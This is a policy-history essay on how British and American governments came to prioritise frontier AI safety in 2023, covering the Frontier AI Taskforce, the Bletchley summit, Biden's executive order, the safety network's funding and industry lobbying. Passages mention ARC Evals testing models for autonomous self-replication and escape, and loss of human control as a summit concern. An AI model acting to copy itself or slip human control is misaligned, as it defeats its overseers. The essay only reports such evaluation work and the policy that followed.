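RAND could be counted either way, since it was an old government contractor with a new grant. The network's people were a small minority on the board, where three of the seven members were security officials, but a majority among the partners who would do the technical work. The government signed up three more partners in the autumn, which Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* lists as Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI. Faculty's chief executive had praised the taskforce in the April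 press release, so the safety network was not the only group with ties to the government.

Nearly all of these people arrived after ministers had taken up AI safety, so they cannot have caused that change. The government adopted the subject by June and hired for it over the summer. This timing counts against the manufactured-agenda account.

Clifford had been advising since April. Nitarshan Rajkumar, whom Donelan recruited, paused his doctorate to join the department the same month. When Hogarth arrived in June, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher among about 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on AI safety. This is generous praise from a chair for a junior colleague, but Hogarth had no obvious reason to invent it, and a lone expert can matter a great deal in a department that has suddenly become interested in his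 subject. Hogarth does not say what Rajkumar proposed or whether any donor had supported him.

The preparation account is stronger at explaining how quickly the taskforce hired researchers. Hogarth said that in eleven weeks he had gone from one researcher with three years' experience to a team with more than fifty years between them, and that such people were among the hardest in the world to hire. Several came from organisations that existed because donors had paid for research on catastrophic risk when governments did not. The taskforce also hired from AI companies, the obvious alternative source. But Hogarth's stated reason for building a public team was to stop the companies "marking their own homework", and a team drawn entirely from them could not have done that.

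ARC Evals' testing is the clearest example of work that was ready before officials wanted it. The non-profit had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before their release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Eight weeks after the progress report, President Biden's order required developers to report test results on self-replication, which neither of RAND's witnesses had raised in the Senate. ARC Evals may not have supplied the clause, since OpenAI and Anthropic also knew about the tests. But people in the safety network had helped to make such testing an established practice before the White House wrote it into an order.

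The British and American cases are also not independent. The progress report listed Jeff Alstott of RAND as one of Hogarth's partners twelve days before he testified to the Senate about thresholds for large models. A resemblance between British and American policy in late 2023 might therefore exist because the same few advisers influenced both governments.

### The complaint about conflicts of interest

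The Citizens, a British campaign group, investigated members of the taskforce in the weeks before the summit and concluded that it was "riddled with conflicts of interest". In its report, the group blamed large technology companies and effective altruism for the government's interest in far-off risks.

The Citizens' report has its strongest findings on the two researchers with the closest links to the movement. Christiano had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, and the report says the centre received extensive funding from bodies linked to effective altruism. For Krueger, the report lists about $2.3 million in grants from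 Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and smaller funders, as well as freelance work mentoring people for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The report presents these connections as an accusation, but they are also what the preparation account would lead one to expect.

The case against the other advisers is weaker. The report notes that Hassabis and another DeepMind founder had invested in Clifford's company, a reasonable thing to ask about while the government is negotiating with DeepMind. For Bengio, it lists $10 million in Google grants since 2016 to Mila, his research institute in Montreal, and the sale of a company he co-founded to ServiceNow, a software firm with British government contracts. Neither explains why he would advise ministers to worry about catastrophe. The report also does not discuss the three security officials or the family doctor, who do not fit its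 thesis.

The government had already partly answered such complaints. Its June announcement described Hogarth's divestments, and the September progress report said that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and that the Treasury's usual controls applied to the money. The Citizens quoted an October press release that dealt only with Hogarth and asked why the same duty did not cover everyone. In principle it did, but the progress report does not say what the other advisers had declared or what the department had asked them to give up, and it was fair to ask about both.

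The critics in Washington objected to private money paying for people in government offices, while The Citizens objected to public money going to private bodies. The British taskforce spent money from the department's own budget, so donors had no hold over salaries there. But years earlier, donors had paid to train the people and support the organisations that the state was now hiring.

### The summit's scope and its declaration

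On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, including a shared understanding of frontier risks and joint research on testing models. It also announced that Clifford and Jonathan Black, the prime minister's two representatives, were starting discussions with other countries and AI companies. Later that month officials limited the summit to frontier AI, which excluded systems that only made pictures. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for a wider scope.

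The government published its own analysis a few days before the summit. According to a summary by the law firm Allen & Overy, *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, the two main concerns were misuse, for example in making weapons, and loss of human control. Loss of control is more prominent in the British analysis than in the American order, which suggests that the safety network's ideas had more influence in Britain, as one would expect when the government had just hired several of the network's researchers.

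Civil servants also had other advisers. The Government Office for Science (2023) consulted more than 50 experts, "often with unreasonable deadlines", for a paper on the future of frontier AI. The work ran from April to September, so it began while the taskforce was still mainly about growth. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's reply to the white paper's consultation, ministers later credited reports by this office and Donelan's department with laying the groundwork for international agreement. Ministers were praising their own departments, so their judgment is not neutral. But outside experts helped with much of this analysis, and there were too many of them for any one faction to have supplied it all.

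The summit's scope also changed under criticism. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the summer proposal had been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity" and had widened to include misinformation after feedback to the government. This agrees with what Amba Kak said at Bletchley. More than 100 civil society organisations still signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity dominated by narrow interests, and unions complained that they had no proper place at it. Most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library instead.

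It is unclear who wrote the Bletchley Declaration. The science department, the Foreign Office and the prime minister's office issued it together, and Clifford and Black led the discussions with other governments beforehand. The text had to satisfy every signatory, including China. The UK government, summing up as chair, said that signatories had agreed to an initial shared understanding of frontier risks and would work towards AI that was "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Those adjectives had been standard in international statements on AI ethics for years. The passage on catastrophic harm appears alongside language from the rival field, much as it does in the executive order.

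Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He saw three camps. Some delegates feared extinction, and others, with Meta prominent among them, were optimistic about the technology. The third group, the "securo-pragmatists", among whom he counted himself, saw AI as a set of separate, manageable security problems. Worry about extinction dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all", and the summit did not resolve the disagreement. Martin thought governments had once wasted effort on a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, so he was unlikely to overlook excessive alarm.

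Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the same conclusion. Delegates discussed misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of control, and the effects of AI on jobs, bias and public information. They concluded that existing systems were relatively easy to control and did not present an existential risk, but they also resolved to define decisions that people should not hand over to AI. The safety network had got ministers to discuss its main concern but had not persuaded them that the danger was close.

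### Sunak's own reasons

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025), the one academic study of the shift in British AI policy, examines how alarm about generative AI changed the government's existing approach to governing it. Using methods of policy analysis that emphasise the role of ideas, Cheung found that the government responded to a perceived crisis, to which she gives most weight, and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity's common interest. She calls the ability to shape what policymakers attend to "digital agenda-setting power" and regards it as a distinct kind of power that can lessen or worsen the effects of digital technology.

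The documents support her account of the shift. She combines two common explanations, that chatbots caused the alarm and that somebody then had to describe AI as a threat to humanity. The Center for AI Safety, the chief executives, the scientists or the newspapers could have supplied that description, and by May all of them were using it. An analysis that looks for the influence of ideas is also likely to find it, so hers needs to be weighed against what the prime minister stood to gain.

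Sunak had a lot to gain from Britain leading on AI safety. The joint statement after the Downing Street meeting, quoted by EM360Tech, called Britain "well-placed to lead the international discussion" on safeguards. PoliticsHome reported that people were billing the summit as his potential legacy, that the subject fascinated him, and that frontier risk was a gap Britain could fill while the US and the EU were already shaping regulation. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the London think tank the Institute for Government, Gill suggested that post-Brexit Britain would want to show it could offer a flexible alternative to the EU. He suspected that Sunak was thinking of his legacy and perhaps also of his own future, since some people were already imagining him in Silicon Valley. Sunak took a post at Anthropic after he lost office, but that can't show what he wanted in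 2023.

These motives explain why Sunak held a summit and wanted it to succeed, but they explain its subject less well. Ministers had wanted Britain to lead the world in AI in March, when they called rules premature, and in April, when the taskforce was supposed to improve public services. Because that ambition did not change, it cannot by itself explain the switch to catastrophic risk in May and June. Sunak must have got the idea that safety was Britain's opportunity from somewhere, and the possible sources are the chief executives, the public warnings of that spring, and advisers such as Clifford. The idea that frontier risk was a gap in the market sounds like an adviser's, although PoliticsHome does not say whose it was.

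Sunak, however, adopted only some of the safety network's priorities, and he legislated for none of them. Gill quotes him as saying before the summit that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust that would deny people the benefits of AI, which is close to the argument of the April press release. He wanted to look serious about AI without burdening industry, and the parts of the network's agenda that succeeded, such as testing, research and international reports, suited that aim. Statutory reporting, which a think tank had suggested in 2022 and his own white paper had raised as a possibility, suited that aim less well, and Britain did not introduce it.

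Newspapers said that Washington had upstaged the summit by releasing the executive order two days before it began. Martin thought one could equally say that the summit had forced the United States to act, an effect Sunak is unlikely to have planned. If he is right, some of the order's speed, which Berger attributes partly to prepared experts, came from Sunak's ambition and the date of the summit. A White House working to a 1 November deadline would have hurried whoever was advising it and welcomed anyone who already had a draft.

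## The order of events and what participants say moved them

London and Washington may have been hurrying each other by the autumn of 2023, but the obvious candidate for what first set them moving is ChatGPT. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks*, it gained a million users in five days and set a record as the fastest-growing application in history. Both governments already had some of the experts and texts they would later use. Buchanan had been in the White House since 2021, a London think tank had suggested monitoring large training runs in 2022, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had come out that October. None of this had produced a rule for frontier models, but eleven months after ChatGPT's release there was an executive order and a summit.

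### From ChatGPT to the executive order

| Date | Weeks after ChatGPT | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | 0 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 7 February 2023 | 10 | Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to testers |
| 14 March | 15 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | 16 | Date on the open letter calling for a pause in training |
| Late March | 16–17 | Biden sees ChatGPT demonstrated in the Oval Office |
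| 29 March | 17 | British white paper puts off any AI statute |
| 4 April | 18 | Biden discusses AI risks with his science advisers |
| 4 May | 22 | Heads of AI companies meet at the White House |
| 24 May | 25 | Sunak discusses existential risk with three chief executives |
| 30 May | 26 | Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 20 June | 29 | Biden meets outside experts and advocates in San Francisco |
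| 21 July | 33 | Seven companies give the White House voluntary commitments |
| 30 October | 48 | Biden signs the executive order |

The press was covering alarm about chatbots before either letter. Bove (2023) reported in *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient* that by 2 March Blake Lemoine was comparing the Bing chatbot to a train wreck he was watching in real time. Google had fired Lemoine after he claimed that one of its systems might be sentient, and few experts took that claim seriously. But his complaint about Bing came almost three weeks before the pause letter, and he was reacting to a product.

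The most vivid evidence for the chatbot explanation is a demonstration in the Oval Office in late March. Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House science office, described it in a 2024 interview with Steven Levy of Wired, which the newsletter Ben's Bites reproduces. She had ChatGPT explain, as if to a six-year-old, a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware that Biden had joked about. ChatGPT then wrote a Supreme Court brief on the case and a song about it in the style of Bruce Springsteen. An image generator made a picture of Biden's dog Commander behind the president's desk. Prabhakar remembered Biden saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

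The Springsteen song helps to date the demonstration, because Biden had just given the singer a medal at a ceremony on 21 March, the day before the date on the pause letter. The demonstration and the letter therefore came within days of each other, and the dates alone do not establish which reached Biden first. But the letter probably did not prompt the demonstration. Levy wrote that Prabhakar had already been teaching senior officials about AI for some time, and the choice of examples suggests that she wanted to show Biden what the software could do.

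After that, the president's statements came quickly. In early April he told technology companies that they had to address the risks of their products to society, the economy and national security (Miller, 2023). In May he told the chief executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". By 20 June the office of his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, was preparing a set of federal actions for the coming weeks and wanted commitments from companies, according to Fortune (2023). The companies made the commitments on 21 July. That day Zakrzewski (2023) reported in the Washington Post that advances in AI, and ChatGPT above all, had "stunned the seasoned president".

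People who advised the White House noticed the change after ChatGPT. A report on the site of KTVZ, an Oregon television station, quoted a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal panel, who described a "wake-up call" in government since ChatGPT and said that the answers would have been very different six months earlier. Several advisers said they had worried that the administration was neglecting AI policy even after it published the Blueprint. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, because the Blueprint and the people behind it were already in place before the chatbots arrived, but senior officials began to meet two or three times a week only afterward. The advisers' account is somewhat more credible because they had less reason to say that their earlier work had failed to attract this attention than to welcome it.

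The chatbot explanation fits the British sequence less well. Seventeen weeks after ChatGPT's release, ministers still treated extinction as a remote possibility for a monitoring unit to watch. Eight weeks later, Sunak was discussing existential threats at Downing Street. ChatGPT was available throughout, so something else must have helped to change what ministers discussed. One candidate is GPT-4, which came out only two weeks before the white paper, too late to affect its drafting. Others are the pause letter and the warnings Geoffrey Hinton gave after he left Google at the start of May. These events came too close together for us to separate their effects by date, but two of the three are warnings, and the British government adopted the vocabulary of the warnings. Biden, by contrast, mostly spoke of society, jobs and security that spring.

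The comparison suggests that the products put AI on the agenda in both capitals, but that the worry about extinction came from people who were voicing it. This conclusion is firmer for Washington, where several people described the change at the time, than for London.

### Who organised the two letters

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, organised the pause letter. It had already organised the earlier open letter with over 8,000 signatures and the 2017 Asilomar conference. Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter, had given the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, so its money did not come mainly from Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety, which did have Open Philanthropy grants, organised the statement on extinction.

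The signatories of the pause letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the letter, so the organisers must have written the text very fast or drafted most of it while they waited for the release. They already had a list of prominent people to approach and a format that had worked before, and donors had paid for both. But without GPT-4 they would have had nothing to pause, and newspapers would probably have given the letter much less space. The letter is therefore evidence for both the preparation account and the chatbot explanation, and one can't sensibly split the credit between them.

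No government imposed the pause the letter proposed. The signatories also asked for watermarks on AI-generated material and oversight of large pools of computing power, and both ideas appeared in the executive order. This is weak evidence that the letter influenced the order, because according to Muehlhauser experts were already drafting the details of similar measures that April, and some supporters of watermarking were not worried about extinction.

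The organisers of the May statement avoided the problem by proposing no action and asking people only to agree with one sentence about extinction. Political leaders could repeat it, as von der Leyen did, without promising anything, and company heads could sign it without changing their plans.

The statement came too late to have influenced Biden's April remarks, the chief executives' visit to the White House on 4 May or the start of the White House staff meetings, which officials said began earlier in the spring. It also came too late for Sunak's meeting on 24 May, unless somebody had an advance copy. It could have affected the summit announcement in June, the company commitments in July and the order in October. The safety network's statement therefore can't be what first got Washington's attention, but it may still have helped to define the danger for officials who were already concerned.

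The two letters are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a single campaign. They came from different organisations with different main donors, and someone who thought a six-month pause absurd could sign the second. The letters themselves must have cost little, so the donors' money mattered mostly because it had kept both organisations running in the years when few journalists would have been interested in them.

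### Public talk and politicians' attention

The chatbot explanation assumes that politicians follow the public. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested that assumption for AI quantitatively, though for an earlier period, January 2017 to December 2019. He made weekly counts of about 4.9 million tweets by members of the public with the hashtag #AI, nearly 1,500 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He also used keyword lists to mark which of them framed AI as a matter of economic innovation, ethics, or competition with other countries. A tweet could count under more than one frame.

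Two series that both rise over three years will look related even if neither affects the other. To deal with this, Schiff regressed one group's weekly count on another's and let a separate model absorb the trend. For the public and Congress, the calculation amounts to

Congress's tweets in week t = β × (public tweets in week t) + n(t)

where n(t) is everything else that moves Congress. He let n(t) follow an ARIMA(0,1,1) process, which means that its change from one week to the next consists of a new random shock plus a fraction of the previous week's shock. The coefficient β then reflects whether weeks with unusually heavy public discussion were also weeks in which members of Congress tweeted unusually often.

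When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI that week, 22.4 per cent above their usual level (p = 0.003). Heavier tweeting by Congress was associated with only a 2.4 per cent rise in public tweeting. Heavier New York Times coverage was associated with a 13.1 per cent rise in tweeting by Congress.

Because this method compares events within the same week, Schiff added a second method, vector autoregression, which predicts each group's activity from all three groups' activity in the previous two weeks. It showed the same pattern. The public's tweets accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention, and Congress had no comparable effect on the public. Schiff notes that this result was not certain in advance, because an earlier study of 100 policy topics had found that the general public does not lead Congress's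 priorities.

The results by frame matter more for the dispute about 2023. When the public talked about AI and the economy, Congress talked about it 20.2 per cent more. The estimated effect for ethics was 13.1 per cent but could easily have been due to chance, and the effect for international competition was close to zero. But the share of Congress's AI tweets that touched on ethics grew from almost zero to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Members of Congress had learned to talk about AI ethics from someone other than the public. Schiff suggests that on military and geopolitical questions they may listen only to experts. If the same pattern held in 2023, ordinary users would have raised overall attention to AI, and specialists would have decided which dangers politicians talked about.

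The study cannot show whether it did hold, because its data stop almost three years before ChatGPT, a limit Schiff acknowledges. He had no category for catastrophic risk, and he notes that a separate "AI safety" frame has since become popular. People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are mostly enthusiasts and professionals rather than typical voters. Schiff also warns against reading the results as proof of causation, because an outside event could have moved both the public and Congress in the same week. That last weakness matters least for the chatbot explanation, which supposes that ChatGPT was such an event.

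### What Biden's aides remember

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work that produced the voluntary commitments and the order. As Biden was about to sign the order, Reed told the Associated Press that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*). Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read bad poetry written by AI, and heard voice cloning, which can fake a whole conversation from three seconds of a person's speech.

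One weekend at Camp David, Biden had also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The film opened in July 2023, so it cannot have started the policy work, and it could have affected the negotiations with the seven companies only in their last days, if at all. Still, a president could encounter the idea of losing control of AI without a think tank, through a film that took the idea from decades of science fiction.

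In the AP report, Boak and O'Brien write that the fake images Biden had seen led him to give priority to labelling and watermarking, and that he wanted to protect older Americans from callers who used a relative's cloned voice. These parts of the order address faults that users could see for themselves, as one would expect if chatbots and image generators drove the policy. Nothing comparable ties his experience to the threshold of 10^26 operations.

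Experts also appear in this account. Biden's science advisory council discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. He questioned executives and civil society groups, and in June he told advocates in San Francisco to "take as long as you need". The article describes talks by two scientists, who were there to show him AI's benefits and do not seem to have come to warn him. One, a Nobel laureate in physics, explained how AI could help trace the origins of the universe, and the other explained how it could model extreme weather.

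Reed gave his account on the day of the signing, and it had a political use, since aides like to describe presidents as curious and decisive. Two weeks earlier, Politico had reported that a billionaire's network of advisers was at work in Washington, so a White House official had a good reason to leave outside advisers out of the story. Reed had also worked with Common Sense Media, an advocacy group concerned with children and technology, from 2015 to 2020, and later went back to head its AI work, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. With that background, he would notice fake voices and the lessons of social media before he noticed bioweapons. None of this makes the account false, and the detail about the dog is some evidence for it, because Reed didn't need it to flatter Biden.

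Prabhakar is a better witness on which issues engaged Biden. When Levy asked her which ones engaged him most after the demonstration, she named none. She said that "his sense of urgency" had changed, and that the staff had deliberately dealt with a broad set of risks, from fraud and discrimination to jobs, intellectual property, and safety and security. Her own priorities had been similar before the order. Asked about the harms in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), in August 2023, she spoke about biased training data, wrongful arrests of Black people after faulty facial recognition, and privacy. She is therefore less likely to have reshaped her memories in 2024. However, she had run the Oval Office demonstration, so she had an interest in presenting it as important.

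Zients recalled Biden saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden also thought the government had been late to deal with social media, and that young Americans' mental health was now suffering as a result. This regret did not come from ChatGPT or the safety network, but it gave him a reason to act quickly when the next technology alarmed him.

### The case that preparation made little difference

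No interviewer in these accounts asked Reed or Prabhakar about field-building, so the case that it made little difference, though a good one, has to rest on what they volunteered. They say the president saw a new tool, remembered social media and ordered his staff to hurry. The staff already had the Blueprint and the federal standards institute's risk framework to work from. Prabhakar had run that institute and the Pentagon's research agency, Darpa, before she joined the White House, so she didn't need anyone to lend her a technical adviser. Unions and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, pressed for the parts of the order that concerned them.

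The White House also took advice from others. Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* reported that the former president helped with the order, and that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led the recommendations on national security. Zients credited "civil society", technology companies, scientists and Barack Obama. The statement of purpose in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weak competition and risks to national security, but not extinction.

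On this evidence, the president would very likely have issued the order even without Open Philanthropy's grants, with most of the same text. His interest and his hurry both had other sources.

The case is weaker on the few clauses about dangerous models. Reed and Prabhakar don't mention think tanks, fellows or open letters, yet RAND has admitted that its researchers gave the White House technical help. Officials would probably leave such help out of an interview about the president whether or not they had used it, so the omission is very little evidence either way. Reed and Prabhakar were also talking about the whole of a very long order, and neither was describing who wrote the reporting duty.

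Another difficulty is that much of the case depends on other kinds of preparation. The Blueprint and the risk framework existed because people had worked on them before anybody outside the field cared. Prabhakar first came to Washington on a congressional fellowship, "on a lark", after finishing her doctorate in 1984. She meant to stay a year, joined Darpa in 1986, and decades later showed ChatGPT to a president. Horizon hopes its fellows will have careers roughly like hers, but hers developed over a far longer period than the one between Horizon's first class and the executive order. These accounts therefore tend to show that most of the order did not need the *safety network's* preparation, not that Biden's staff could have written it without any preparation.

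### Witnesses closer to the safety network

Ben Buchanan gives a different account. He was director for technology and national security before becoming special adviser on AI, according to the introduction in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). The host of Washington AI Network's *Exclusive interview White House special advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024) dates the new post to June 2023. After the administration had left office, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* that he and his colleagues "were building a foundation" for something that would not arrive while they were in power, meaning AI far more capable than the models of 2023.

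That motive has little to do with fake pictures of a dog, and it is what one would expect from a man who had come from CSET if the preparation account were right. The timing of his appointments fits both explanations, since he joined the White House the year before ChatGPT came out and got the AI post once the president was interested.

Buchanan had reasons to describe the policy this way. Trump had revoked the order, and "a foundation" is a flattering description of a policy that did not last. It also answers Klein's complaint that the administration had done too little. Klein asked why, if officials believed that the most important technology in history was two or three years away, the conversation about what to do so often trailed off. Foresight is also easier to claim afterwards. But Buchanan also had a political reason to avoid talk of preparing for superhuman machines, because it invites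 the suggestion that a donor's ideas had followed him into government. His testimony is decent evidence that one senior official shared the network's central expectation. It does not show where he got it, and the companies building the systems were saying much the same.

Rishi Sunak used the strongest language about AI of any head of government that year. Shortly before the summit he warned that "humanity could lose control of AI completely", and then said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Reason, a libertarian magazine that thought the warnings overdone, quoted a reply from Dragos Tudorache, who was working on the AI Act in the European Parliament. He said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". Tudorache was defending his own law, but his remark is relevant to Sunak's motives. Sunak would probably have done more than hold a conference and fund a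 testing team if the warnings had thoroughly frightened him, but he would hardly have needed to build the team if he had only borrowed the language for a summit.

Sunak's public explanation was that AI's pioneers had warned him, while Biden's aides said the president had seen what the technology could do. Politicians choose explanations that suit them, and Sunak was about to host some of those pioneers. Still, the difference fits the documents, since the British texts gave more space to loss of control than the American order did.

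The most direct claim that preparation worked comes from people outside the network. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a meeting in Britain where four regulators, five university researchers and four people from think tanks, civil society and business discussed how to govern AI systems that form long relationships with their users. The group began by asking why the AI safety community had done so well with governments, and pointed to the spread of national safety institutes and summits. They allowed that public excitement about existential risk might have helped, but attributed the community's success to its fit with what officials wanted, which was numbers, concrete measures such as red-team exercises, and additions to existing rules rather than sweeping new ones.

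If they are right, the safety network had found a way around its small numbers, which were a weakness under Belfield's conditions. Testers could give a minister a score for how well a model helped with a dangerous task, and that was enough to start an institute. The workshop's explanation also accounts for why governments frightened of AI chose model evaluations over licences, bans or doing nothing, which the chatbot explanation leaves open.

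The testimony has its own flaws. The participants wanted behavioural science to have the same success, so they had an incentive to credit something they could copy rather than luck or timing. Most of them worked on AI safety or on critical theory about AI. Pi and colleagues report little disagreement, and they present the paper as their own synthesis, not as a record of what the group agreed.

The dates are a bigger problem. The workshop's example of a well-made evaluation framework is the UK AI Safety Institute's from 2024, after the government had decided to create the institute. Evaluations of that kind cannot have persuaded Sunak in May 2023. ARC Evals' tests are the better example because they came first. How well the workshop's explanation fits 2023 depends on whether officials knew of those tests when they chose testing as their policy, or learned of them only once they were looking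 for testers.

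## Industry access and lobbying

Officials could also have heard of such tests from the companies. On 16 May 2023, eight days before Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that models should have to pass specific safety tests before release. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". ARC Evals had already run such tests on OpenAI's models, so the idea may still have come from the network.

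### What Altman asked the Senate for

At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make if in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence, a set of safety tests, and audits by independent experts. He promised to send Kennedy's office a longer list of dangerous capabilities to test for. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to fall mainly on the few firms able to train such models, including his own.

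The law firm Pillsbury lists four senators who supported a federal AI agency, including Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Richard Durbin. Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thanked Altman and IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, for also meeting senators "privately". Altman, the head of a company, had brought a ready plan to legislators who lacked expertise and wanted a plan. The preparation account describes the same situation, but with researchers supplying the plan.

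Altman's plan would also have had little effect on OpenAI at the time, which made it easy for the company to support strict rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was not meant for "what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, which nobody had built.

The hearing fits less well with the idea that Altman was trying to direct attention to extinction. Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman accepted the suggestion and talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher on the same panel, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. He may have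 thought the subject would sound strange in a Senate hearing, but he passed up an obvious chance to raise it.

If the companies talked about distant dangers to distract the Senate, it wasn't working in May, when the senators asked mostly about present or near-term problems. Marsha Blackburn wanted to know who would pay Nashville's songwriters, Amy Klobuchar worried about false polling places and the collapse of local newspapers, and Alex Padilla asked about languages other than English.

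### The July commitments

The White House made its first agreement on frontier models with AI companies. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists eight non-binding commitments by the seven companies that signed on 21 July, including internal and external testing before release. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) adds that the companies would share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) describes the administration as the broker of the deal.

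The dates do not support one version of the company account, in which firms made these promises to avoid laws. The White House's fact sheet for the deal, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, said that the administration was already developing an executive order. A little over three months later, that order required developers to report their test results.

A better explanation is that by July 2023 the White House knew from the voluntary commitments what the largest developers would accept, and October's executive order then made part of it compulsory. Firms that were already testing their models lost little by this. The commitments alone don't show whether the companies offered these terms or officials asked for them, since both sides presented the result as their own achievement. The drafts they exchanged would show who proposed the terms.

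### The argument that extinction was a distraction

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decisions, has made the best-known case that talk of extinction served the companies. The week after the Bletchley summit, Marsh wrote in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that the organisations working on frontier risks often had links to leading technologists and technology companies. He argued that they did not need government support because they were already well funded and journalists liked their subject. Meanwhile, algorithms were already making harmful decisions about welfare payments, credit scores and police reports, and the people affected had little power to object.

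Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent on lobbying the EU the previous year with the roughly €2 million a year that the European AI & Society Fund spent on advocacy. The comparison exaggerates the gap in AI spending, because the first figure covers the companies' lobbying on all subjects and the second covers only one fund. He also acknowledged that the explanation could be innocent, since technologists may find the newest systems more interesting than the harms of older ones.

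Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, also for AlgorithmWatch, goes further. He argues that tobacco companies defended themselves by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, while AI companies exaggerate future harm so that present harm looks small and only they seem able to control the technology. His best evidence is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the sentence about extinction and seconds later praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had adopted. He also notes that a Commission document from 2021 and an American one from 2016 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

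The older documents show that the worry was new to these governments, but not who brought it to them. Kayser-Bril attributes the sentence to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but the Center for AI Safety organised it with help from Open Philanthropy grants. The idea had circulated in small institutes since the early 2000s, well before there was a chatbot business to protect. Kayser-Bril concedes that executives more likely noticed the story was useful and repeated it than followed a secret plan. This is plausible, but it means the companies amplified an idea that came from the safety network.

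Kayser-Bril points out that the nuclear industry, which does carry a risk of catastrophe, always played it down, and he takes this as a sign of how novel the AI companies' trick is. But other industries may have avoided such warnings because telling governments that your product could kill everyone invites them to ban it. Some AI executives may have given the warning because they believed it. Altman told the senators that his fear of serious harm was a large part of why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI, which may have been true even though he had an interest in saying it.

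### What companies asked for in Brussels

Altman spent the weeks after the Senate hearing touring capitals and calling for global regulation, but OpenAI had lobbied for looser rules in Brussels the year before. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports, based on European Commission records obtained by TIME, that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. They worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency and human oversight.

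In September 2022 the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. The company recommended scrapping an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work. It also asked for exemptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

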